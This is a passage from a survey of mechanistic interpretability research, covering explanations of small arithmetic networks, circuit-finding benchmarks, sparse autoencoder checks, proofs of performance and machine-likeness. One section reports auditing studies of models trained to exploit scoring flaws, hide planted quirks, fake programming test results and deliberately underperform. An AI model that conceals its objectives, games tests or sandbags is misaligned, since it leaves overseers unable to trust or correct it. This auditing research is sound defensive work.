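Zhong and colleagues tested every input and showed that the MLP in the pizza explanation doubles the angle, but they did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) offers a more detailed account. It treats the ReLU neurons as carrying out numerical integration, in which many small contributions add up to an approximate integral.

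*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number below 15. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 8. The networks add modulo 59, which is prime, so they cannot use exact remainders. Instead, each group of neurons favours answers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and only the right answer is favoured by every group. The study found this pattern in both kinds of network.

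These accounts are compatible if they describe different levels of detail. At a coarse level, both networks combine several periodic clues about the answer. At a finer level, one multiplies the clues and the other averages them, which leads to different scores and weaknesses. Anyone who claims that two networks use the same algorithm has to specify the level of detail.

### Two readings of group multiplication

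Researchers have also disagreed about how one kind of network combines two rearrangements of five items, which is like working out the order of five cards after two shuffles. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that a trained network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices to represent the combined shuffle, and compares the result with each possible answer. The matrices come from irreducible representations, sets of matrices that follow the rules of combination and do not split into smaller sets. The sines and cosines in modular addition are also irreducible representations, as *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) points out, so this proposal extended the clock algorithm to other tasks.

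In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the networks and found no evidence that they multiplied matrices, apart from a simple case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They argued that the neurons instead test simple facts about the result.

Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined shuffle takes the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to an intermediate position, and the second shuffle moves the card in one of the intermediate positions to position 5. If these two intermediate positions match, the combined shuffle takes position 1 to position 5. The neuron gives each intermediate position a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracts the number for one shuffle from the number for the other. The difference is zero only if the positions match. ReLU sets negative differences to zero,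 so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. With five starting positions and five final ones, 25 such tests identify the combined shuffle. All the shuffles that take position 1 to position 5 form a coset.

On this account, only the difference from zero matters, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network, because one neuron could then detect mismatches of both signs. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a billionth. Reversing the sign of both shuffles' numbers did no harm, but reversing the sign for only one shuffle reduced accuracy to zero. They also showed mathematically why counting shared cosets would produce much of the evidence that had seemed to favour matrices.

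Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. For five cards, there can be five evenly spaced vectors, and each shuffle rearranges them in the same way as the cards. Each neuron compares a pair of these vectors. Its weights therefore come from an irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

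They tested each explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should let the program skip some of that computation, but the program must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%.

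For about half the networks, their explanation also gave no guarantee, and in many of these they found structure it did not cover. Yet all 100 networks had the properties the earlier teams had reported. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and got results in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation. Failing to get a guarantee does not count strongly against an explanation either, since the program may have been more conservative than necessary.

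### When any algorithm fits any network

To match an algorithm's variables to parts of a network, researchers usually transform the activations with a reversible function, the alignment map $\phi$, rather than match the variables to whole neurons. They then swap some of the transformed numbers and transform everything back. The map is usually linear, which amounts to choosing new directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

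Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this restriction and under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main condition is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough map can look up the value of every variable in the algorithm for that input. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of values into activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. This works only if, for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that lead to it. The network must also have enough neurons to hold the variables, and there must be no more inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text.

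Their experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. They tested a one-variable algorithm for the indirect-object task, in which the variable records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, this algorithm had an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task, though less well. The map itself must have supplied much of the computation.

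Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about physical objects in 1988. A rock in the sun passes through physical states $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. To show that it runs a program whose states go A, B, A, someone can label $r_1$ and $r_3$ as A and $r_2$ as B. By this standard, a rock implements every finite automaton, the kind of machine that Moore studied. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that running a program also requires the right transitions in situations that did not occur. IIA includes a similar requirement because it tests what a network does after a change. Sutter and colleagues show that this requirement isn't enough if the labels can be arbitrarily complicated.

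The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while that of an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Using linear maps to show that information is stored linearly would also be circular. And linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they may also supply part of the answer.

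Another reply is to require the map to work on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. This test is useful, but its result depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs, since the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. A map can also be hard to learn in practice. For one algorithm in another task, IIA stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity.

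Researchers could also prefer simpler maps. As training went on, non-linear maps with only one or two layers became good enough for a perfect score, so the complexity a map needs does reflect something about the network. But it is hard to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who use probes debated the same question without settling it. A precaution from that debate also applies here: researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and credit the explanation only for the improvement over that result.

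### Living with several explanations

Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same events. Accepting several explanations is reasonable as long as they agree about the cases that matter. The arithmetical and logical descriptions of Network A are equally good for predicting yes or no, but not for predicting the exact output after a swap. Accepting several explanations works less well when someone has to make a formal statement about the network. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit for a regulator only if at least 80% of defensible analyses support it. The best-supported statement about GPT-2 reached about half that share.

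A more cautious response is to claim only what the explanations share. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. In both descriptions of Network A, the second neuron is active only when both inputs are on, and it pushes the answer towards no.

Researchers can test whether two networks share an explanation without knowing what it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) alter the parts of each network that do not affect the task to produce variants that should work the same way. If two networks share an algorithm, one network's activations should be about as similar to the other's as to those of its own variants. They tested this on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks that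 sorted the list scored 0.01 on average against networks that counted duplicates, while networks that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 against one another. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored far higher within each family than between families, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The test relies on knowing which parts don't affect the task, so any mistakes in identifying the circuits carry over to its results.

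Researchers who claim only what the candidate mechanisms share may have little left to claim, as with Mahale's circuits. To claim more, they need further criteria for choosing among the candidates. Méloux and colleagues found that the obvious criterion, picking the smallest circuit, did not narrow the candidates to one. They also ask why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise different explanation.

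Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is a correct explanation to find, because a network that generalises contains one underlying explanation of its behaviour, made up of its own computations over the representations it has learned. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. In a companion paper, they propose judging explanations by explanatory virtues, qualities philosophers of science have long valued in theories, such as simplicity and the ability to unify separate findings.

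Requiring the steps to match rules out explanations that fit only the outputs, such as the claim that a network counts when it actually compares. This requirement does not by itself answer Sutter and colleagues, because someone still has to decide which translations between steps and activations to allow. The explanatory virtues can help with that decision, since a codebook with an entry for every input is neither simple nor unifying. They also favour Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' account of the shuffling networks, because it explains why both earlier teams saw what they did and is specific enough for a program to check. But researchers who weigh simplicity and scope differently could still choose different explanations, and nobody yet has a rule for weighing them.

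## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

Researchers have no rule for choosing between explanations, but they can still check the methods that produce them. They build or train a network whose mechanism they know and see whether a method finds it. A good faithfulness score on GPT-2 can't replace this check, because nobody knows for certain which circuit GPT-2 uses. Neuroscientists have likewise tried their methods on a microprocessor, because its engineers know how it works.

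### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that change the value at each position separately become MLPs, and operations that select certain positions and average their values become attention heads.

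One example program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", an MLP marks each "x" as 1 and every other token as 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks over the current and earlier positions, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 entries, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions. Because the entry holding the marks is known, anyone can check whether a method for locating them finds the right one.

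Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues made some of them more realistic by training a projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in overlapping directions, but components that had been entirely zero stayed that way.

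### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from compiled programs, and the other was a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for identifying indirect objects. For each network, they decided in advance which attention heads and MLPs should implement each part of the circuit. During training, they swapped activations between inputs, as in the test for causal abstraction, and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the output the circuit would give.

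This alone is not enough, because components outside the circuit can still affect the output. Suppose the circuit should compute $3x+2$ and one neuron correctly supplies $3x$. A second neuron could add $x$ while a third subtracts it. These two cancel out, so the network passes every test that swaps only the first neuron. Swapping just the second or third, however, changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They continued training until the networks passed both kinds of test on every example in a validation set.

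### Which methods find the circuit

Most automatic search methods rank a network's connections by importance. When researchers know the true circuit, they can score a ranking by the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC did better than subnetwork probing on 16 of their networks. ACDC tests connections by patching them and discards those with little effect, while subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had found no clear difference between the two methods. ACDC did about as well as a faster method that estimates the effect of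 each patch from gradients at several points between two inputs. A simpler version of that faster method, which uses a single gradient, did poorly.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested more methods on another network with a planted indirect-object circuit. They also tested them on GPT-2 small, where they could only measure how far the performance of circuits of various sizes differed from the full model's, so the best score is 0.

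| How the method ranks connections | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Single gradient, activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Single gradient, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Several gradients between two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learning which connections to switch off | 0.74 | 0.03 |

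Patching each connection separately gave the best result on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that this method is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. But too few examples should push a score towards 0.5, not below it, so there may be another cause. Using average activations made the single-gradient method much worse on GPT-2 but slightly better on the planted circuit. The comparison uses only one planted network, and even random rankings scored 0.44, so small differences mean little. Still, the results give a reason not to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits is also the best at finding the true one.

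Mueller and colleagues also tested methods for finding where a model's activations represent a variable, such as the country a city is in. The best method used a proposed algorithm for the task to learn directions in the activations. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual entries of the activation vectors. For the country variable in Llama 3.1 8B, the learned directions averaged 58% across layers, compared with 53% for individual entries and 50% for autoencoder features.

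None of these methods found good evidence for a variable that records whether to carry the 1 in addition. In Gemma 2 2B they did no better than chance. The methods may have missed the variable, or the model may add without it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. The test can't distinguish these explanations because nobody built the variable into the model.

Researchers later competed to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped entrants find circuits, while non-linear methods did much better at finding variables. The second comparison would be worth repeating on untrained models, because Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

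### Recovering known features

Sparse autoencoders can be tested in a similar way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 entries, and checked how many of the true directions each found.

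When all the features were equally common, three of the four methods explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them recovered only 3. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active entries for each activation, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

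These figures may not carry over to language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, several times the typical value in 4,096 dimensions, so the experiment's features interfere with one another more. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

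### Auditing models with a hidden quirk

In some tests, trainers plant a hidden objective or quirk in a language model instead of a circuit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found it. Auditors can't repeat a test like this once they know the answer.

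Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor in *AuditBench* so that they could run many audits. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 quirks, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some copies learned their quirk from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to reveal its quirk, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a stronger method that also penalised answers that revealed the quirk. This produced 56 models.

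The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that each model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. It could set the model's instructions and chat with it, and in most tests the auditor had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone. The best tools had another language model write many varied prompts, then gave the agent all of the audited model's replies. These tools did not use the model's internals, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%, depending on the kind of prompt. The five internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They lowered it by about 3.5 points on models with the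 stronger concealment training.

Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. One model's quirk was scepticism of AI regulation, and the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the tools that sent varied prompts, the agent found it in 15.

These success rates depend on how well the agent used each tool. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of such problems' inputs and outputs, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Several internal tools also read activations from only 50 general prompts, while the best external tools could test a suspicion with new prompts. The results therefore don't establish that activations contain less useful information than replies do.

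Sheshadri and colleagues cite two studies in which internal access seemed more valuable. In one, auditors who studied only the models' behaviour could not identify those that deliberately underperformed. In the other, an agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training and inferred the subject of that training more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This comparison requires access to the earlier version of the model.

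*Pando* (2026) suggests that the value of internal access also depends on whether a model gives true explanations of its behaviour. The researchers controlled whether models with planted behaviours gave true explanations, false ones or none. When the explanations were true, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When they were false or missing, the internal method that stood out was gradient-based attribution, which estimates how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

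Every model in AuditBench had a planted quirk and the agent had ten guesses, so its success rates don't show how often it would report a quirk in a model without one. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for medical models. The researchers plant three kinds of flaw, fix the judging rules before any audit, and include controls to check for false findings. The auditor sees only the model's predictions and must report its findings in a form that a program can check.

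### How planted mechanisms differ from learned ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted mechanism may be tidier than one that ordinary training produces. Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with compiled and ordinarily trained ones on the same tasks. The distribution of weights in their networks was much closer to that of the ordinarily trained networks than the compiled networks' distribution was. Their networks were also more like the ordinarily trained ones in how removing the components that ACDC rejected affected accuracy.

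Each network still did only one small task, whereas a language model does many with the same weights. Setting components outside the circuit to zero sometimes changed the output, which may mean that the planted circuits were not exactly the ones the networks used. The gradients were also unusually small, possibly because training had continued until the networks matched their circuits perfectly.

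Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will be unreliable on large ones. This is reasonable unless the planting itself causes the failure. The small gradients could explain why the single-gradient method did poorly on their networks. The same method scored 0.73 to 0.78 on Mueller and colleagues' planted circuit.

AuditBench gives some idea of how much the planting method matters. Average success across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned quirks from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% for models that had learned the same quirks from conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that brief, narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations, so planted quirks may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. But an accidental quirk might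 be easier to find because nobody trained the model to hide it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), discussing earlier audits of models with planted behaviours, says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with those would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally. Nobody has directly measured the difference, because that would require a large, ordinarily trained model whose mechanism researchers already knew by other means.

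### Networks with nothing learned to find

Researchers can also apply a method to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be wrong.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which highlighted words in new texts activated the feature. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. But scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time it appeared.

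Random networks can produce readable features because they preserve some of the structure of the text. If "cabinet" always enters the network as the same vector, an autoencoder can learn a feature that responds only to "cabinet", and that feature is easy to describe. Arguably, the autoencoder is correctly interpreting the little that a random network does.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that better distinguished trained networks from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as it would if features there were more abstract. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not increase. Features can therefore score high on readability even if they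 merely identify words.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. They trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but fixed some of the weights at random values or limited how far they could move from them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. Under the mildest restriction, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This still leaves considerable room to learn, since such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. But if these autoencoders do about as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests, passing those tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

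*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 unrelated quantities and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass.

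The paper deliberately repeats this mistake with a version of BERT whose weights are random. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's accuracy should be compared with that of the same probe on random networks, rather than with guessing, because a random network can pass on information about which words a review contains. For example, Rubin and colleagues' probe beat guessing by 87 percentage points early in training, but beat the same probe on an untrained network by only 61.

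Different baselines rule out different explanations. If researchers keep the trained word vectors but randomise everything else, they can tell whether the information was already in those vectors. Comparing with a partly trained model can show whether later training added anything. The paper treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against such alternatives. It also describes beating a random network as a weak test, because several incompatible explanations could pass it.

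### Turning an explanation into a proof

Proofs of performance can test an explanation of a network that was trained in the ordinary way, with nothing planted in it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used this method to compare explanations of the shuffling networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to an average accuracy of 99.92%.

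The proposed explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by roughly 3.4. The order of the numbers and the direct route around the head hardly matter.

Checking every input would mean running the network $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) times. A shorter proof uses the way the head mixes its inputs. For example, the network must output 40 for the sequence 10, 25, 40, 7 if it outputs 40 for every sequence that ends in 7, contains 40 and has either 10 or 25, but not both, in any remaining places. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. It guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3% and needs about four million times less computation than checking every input.

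Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. For example, they may assume that the attention a number receives depends only on its size. One such proof needed about a sixteenth as much computation as the previous one, but it had to make worst-case assumptions about more of the network, and its guarantee fell to 70.2%. The guarantee fell to 34.9% without a technique that keeps the worst-case assumptions about different parts of the calculation consistent with each other.

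Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and those that left less of the network unexplained tended to be shorter. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was better for networks whose attention more closely followed the single pattern based on size. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging mechanistic explanations found by any method, because the proofs measure accuracy and simplicity together. A false explanation cannot prove that a network is more accurate than it is.

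Having to assume the worst case is a serious problem for larger networks. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't establish their signs has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

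## The argument for treating trained networks as engineered machines

Gross and colleagues tried to prove that a trained network does its job, much as a software engineer might prove that a program meets its specification. Interpretability researchers have long compared networks to software. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Nelson Elhage and colleagues likened their work to turning complicated binaries back into readable source code. A binary is the machine instructions that a compiler produces from a programmer's code, and reverse engineers work out how it functions when they don't have that code.

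Chris Olah developed the comparison in 2022, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the computer's memory. Nobody can make sense of a computer's memory as one long string of ones and zeros, so a reverse engineer has to find out which stretches hold which variables. For Olah, neurons or feature directions play the part of variables, and researchers need to find them before they can explain much else. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the website that hosts the essay, describes it as an informal note on intuitions. Spelled out as an argument, the reasoning is roughly this:

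1. A trained network is an artefact that people can inspect, copy and rerun exactly.
2. Its training objective gives it a function, as a specification does for a program.
3. It divides into parts that have stable roles and interact only in limited ways.
4. Researchers can therefore reverse engineer it, as they can a compiled program.

### What makes a system machine-like

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of thinking the design stance. Someone who takes the design stance towards an alarm clock assumes it will do what its designer intended, and so can predict when it will ring without opening it. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the ring from the clock's materials and the laws of physics. If the clock is broken, only the physical stance still works. Hearts and other organs have no designer, but Dennett took the design stance towards them too, because natural selection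 shaped them to do something useful. Someone who takes the design stance towards a network asks what each part is for. This is a good way to come up with hypotheses, but it doesn't confirm them.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon explained why complex systems so often have separable parts. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. An unfinished watch of Tempus's falls apart at every interruption. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces and then combines ten units at a time, so an interruption costs only the unit in hand. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each piece, Tempus's chance of finishing a watch in one go is

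$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

while Hora's chance of finishing a unit is $0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$. Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. He expected such systems to be nearly decomposable, meaning that pieces interact strongly within a unit and weakly between units. An investigator can then study one unit over a short period almost as if the others did not exist.

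Gradient descent does not build a network the way either watchmaker builds a watch. It can adjust every weight at every step, and a half-trained network does not lose its progress when someone pauses the training. Simon's argument therefore gives no direct reason to expect networks to be nearly decomposable, although they might be for other reasons.

The philosopher Arnon Levy argued in *Machine-Likeness and Explanation by Decomposition* (2014) that a system lends itself to explanation in terms of parts when its parts differ from one another and the local relations between them matter. A clock meets both conditions, so swapping two gears of different sizes will stop it, but a gas meets neither, so swapping two of its molecules changes nothing of interest. On this account, a system can be more or less machine-like, whether or not anyone designed it. GPT-2 small is machine-like to some extent,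 because its name mover and duplicate token heads do different things and the connections between heads affect the answer.

### Exact access

Few people dispute that those who hold a network's weights can inspect it exactly, though this doesn't guarantee that the network has parts worth finding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "the strange science" because it uses experiments to study a mathematical object. They compare its researchers to a physicist who could see and move every atom. Researchers can repeat experiments exactly, and they can damage one copy of a network and compare it with an intact one.

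### An objective is not a blueprint

A training objective is like the specification for a bridge, which lists the loads the bridge must carry, rather than the blueprint, which shows where the beams go. Networks A and B meet the same specification, although one counts and the other compares. The objective gives a function at most to the network as a whole, not to any part of it. McCoy and colleagues used the objective to predict which mistakes language models would make, but this was a prediction about outputs.

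Searching for a solution also differs from designing one. Engineers usually separate parts with different purposes so that each is easier to test, repair or replace. Gradient descent changes each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss, even if that links two computations an engineer would have kept separate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this difference, writing that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown," but they believe that trained networks contain explanations researchers can extract. They reason that structure makes things compressible. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. Training data inherit regularities like this from the world, and a network that does well on new examples must have captured some of them. Its internal computation is therefore a kind of condensed account of the data. A network trained on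 random labels has no regularities to capture, so it can only memorise.

This is a reason to expect structure without a designer, but people might not be able to understand that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They therefore conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise (the Principle of Explanatory Optimism). If this conjecture is false, they consider mechanistic interpretability intractable. They also accept that networks may memorise some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. For example, if Othello-GPT works out the board from a large collection of local rules, an accurate account of it might be nearly as long as the list of rules.

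### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

The claim that networks divide into parts with limited interaction is easier to test, and the best-known warning about it comes from electronics. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that no person designed. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, and used a chip whose internal connections a computer can reset. A program tried 50 random arrangements of a 10-by-10 block of cells, kept the ones that did best, and mixed and altered them to make the next generation. The circuits had no clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to keep a circuit's parts in step. Within 5,000 generations, the program found an arrangement that did the task perfectly.

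Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and about a third did. A few of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. They presumably affected it through some physical route, such as the shared power supply. The same arrangement also worked worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip. The program had been scoring real circuits, so it kept any physical effect that helped.

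A researcher with only the wiring diagram would have been wrong about which parts of this circuit interact. Neural networks do not have quite the same problem, because influence passes only along the connections in the program, and a copy on another chip gives practically the same results. But trained networks can also rely on side effects. For instance, the rescaling step behind some self-repair makes every component's contribution depend on the size of all the others. A transformer's wiring diagram also rules out very few interactions, because nearly every component can read what all the earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Researchers therefore have to measure how strongly the parts interact.

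One way is to remove two parts separately and then together. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the output, the interaction between parts $P$ and $Q$ is

$$I(P,Q)=\Delta(P\text{ and }Q)-\Delta(P)-\Delta(Q)$$

When both inputs to Network A are on, removing the first hidden neuron changes the output by −2, removing the second changes it by +2, and removing both leaves it unchanged. The interaction is zero, so a researcher can study the two neurons' effects on the output one at a time. Suppose instead that either of two attention heads can supply a name without the other. Removing one head then leaves the logit difference unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 4, so the interaction is −4.

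### The same skull drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs look identical but whose parts are very different. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture, computing a pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site altered the networks behind their choices to make the next set. Nobody set a goal, but over many generations visitors found pictures of butterflies, cars and a skull.

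The researchers converted the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers but random initial weights and trained it by gradient descent to produce the same skull. Because the only inputs are pixel positions, they could draw each neuron's response to every possible input as an image.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The network uses only 24 distinct patterns, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has many more patterns, and none is symmetric before the final output. Changing certain single weights in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or made one eye wink, while changing single weights in the trained network produced only meaningless distortions.

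For example, a network can compute the symmetric function $|x|$ with one neuron that outputs $|x|$ directly, or with two neurons, one for each side, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Doubling the weight into the single neuron stretches both sides equally, but doubling the weight into one of the ReLU neurons changes only one side and breaks the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits one idea into disconnected pieces like these, and entangled if it mixes things that should be independent.

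The trained network still looked disorderly when examined through combinations of neurons instead of single ones, using the main directions of variation in its activations. It also looked disorderly when many weights were changed at once in random directions. Networks that used only ReLU neurons gave similar results.

The comparison has a few limits. The trained network saw every pixel of its only picture, so it never faced new inputs, where general rules would have helped. Picbreeder's visitors chose among altered versions of each network, which may have favoured networks that still drew sensible pictures after small changes. Gradient descent also failed to reproduce the pictures when the researchers used Picbreeder's original wiring. The researchers do not claim that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks, or that gradient descent must always produce fractured representations.

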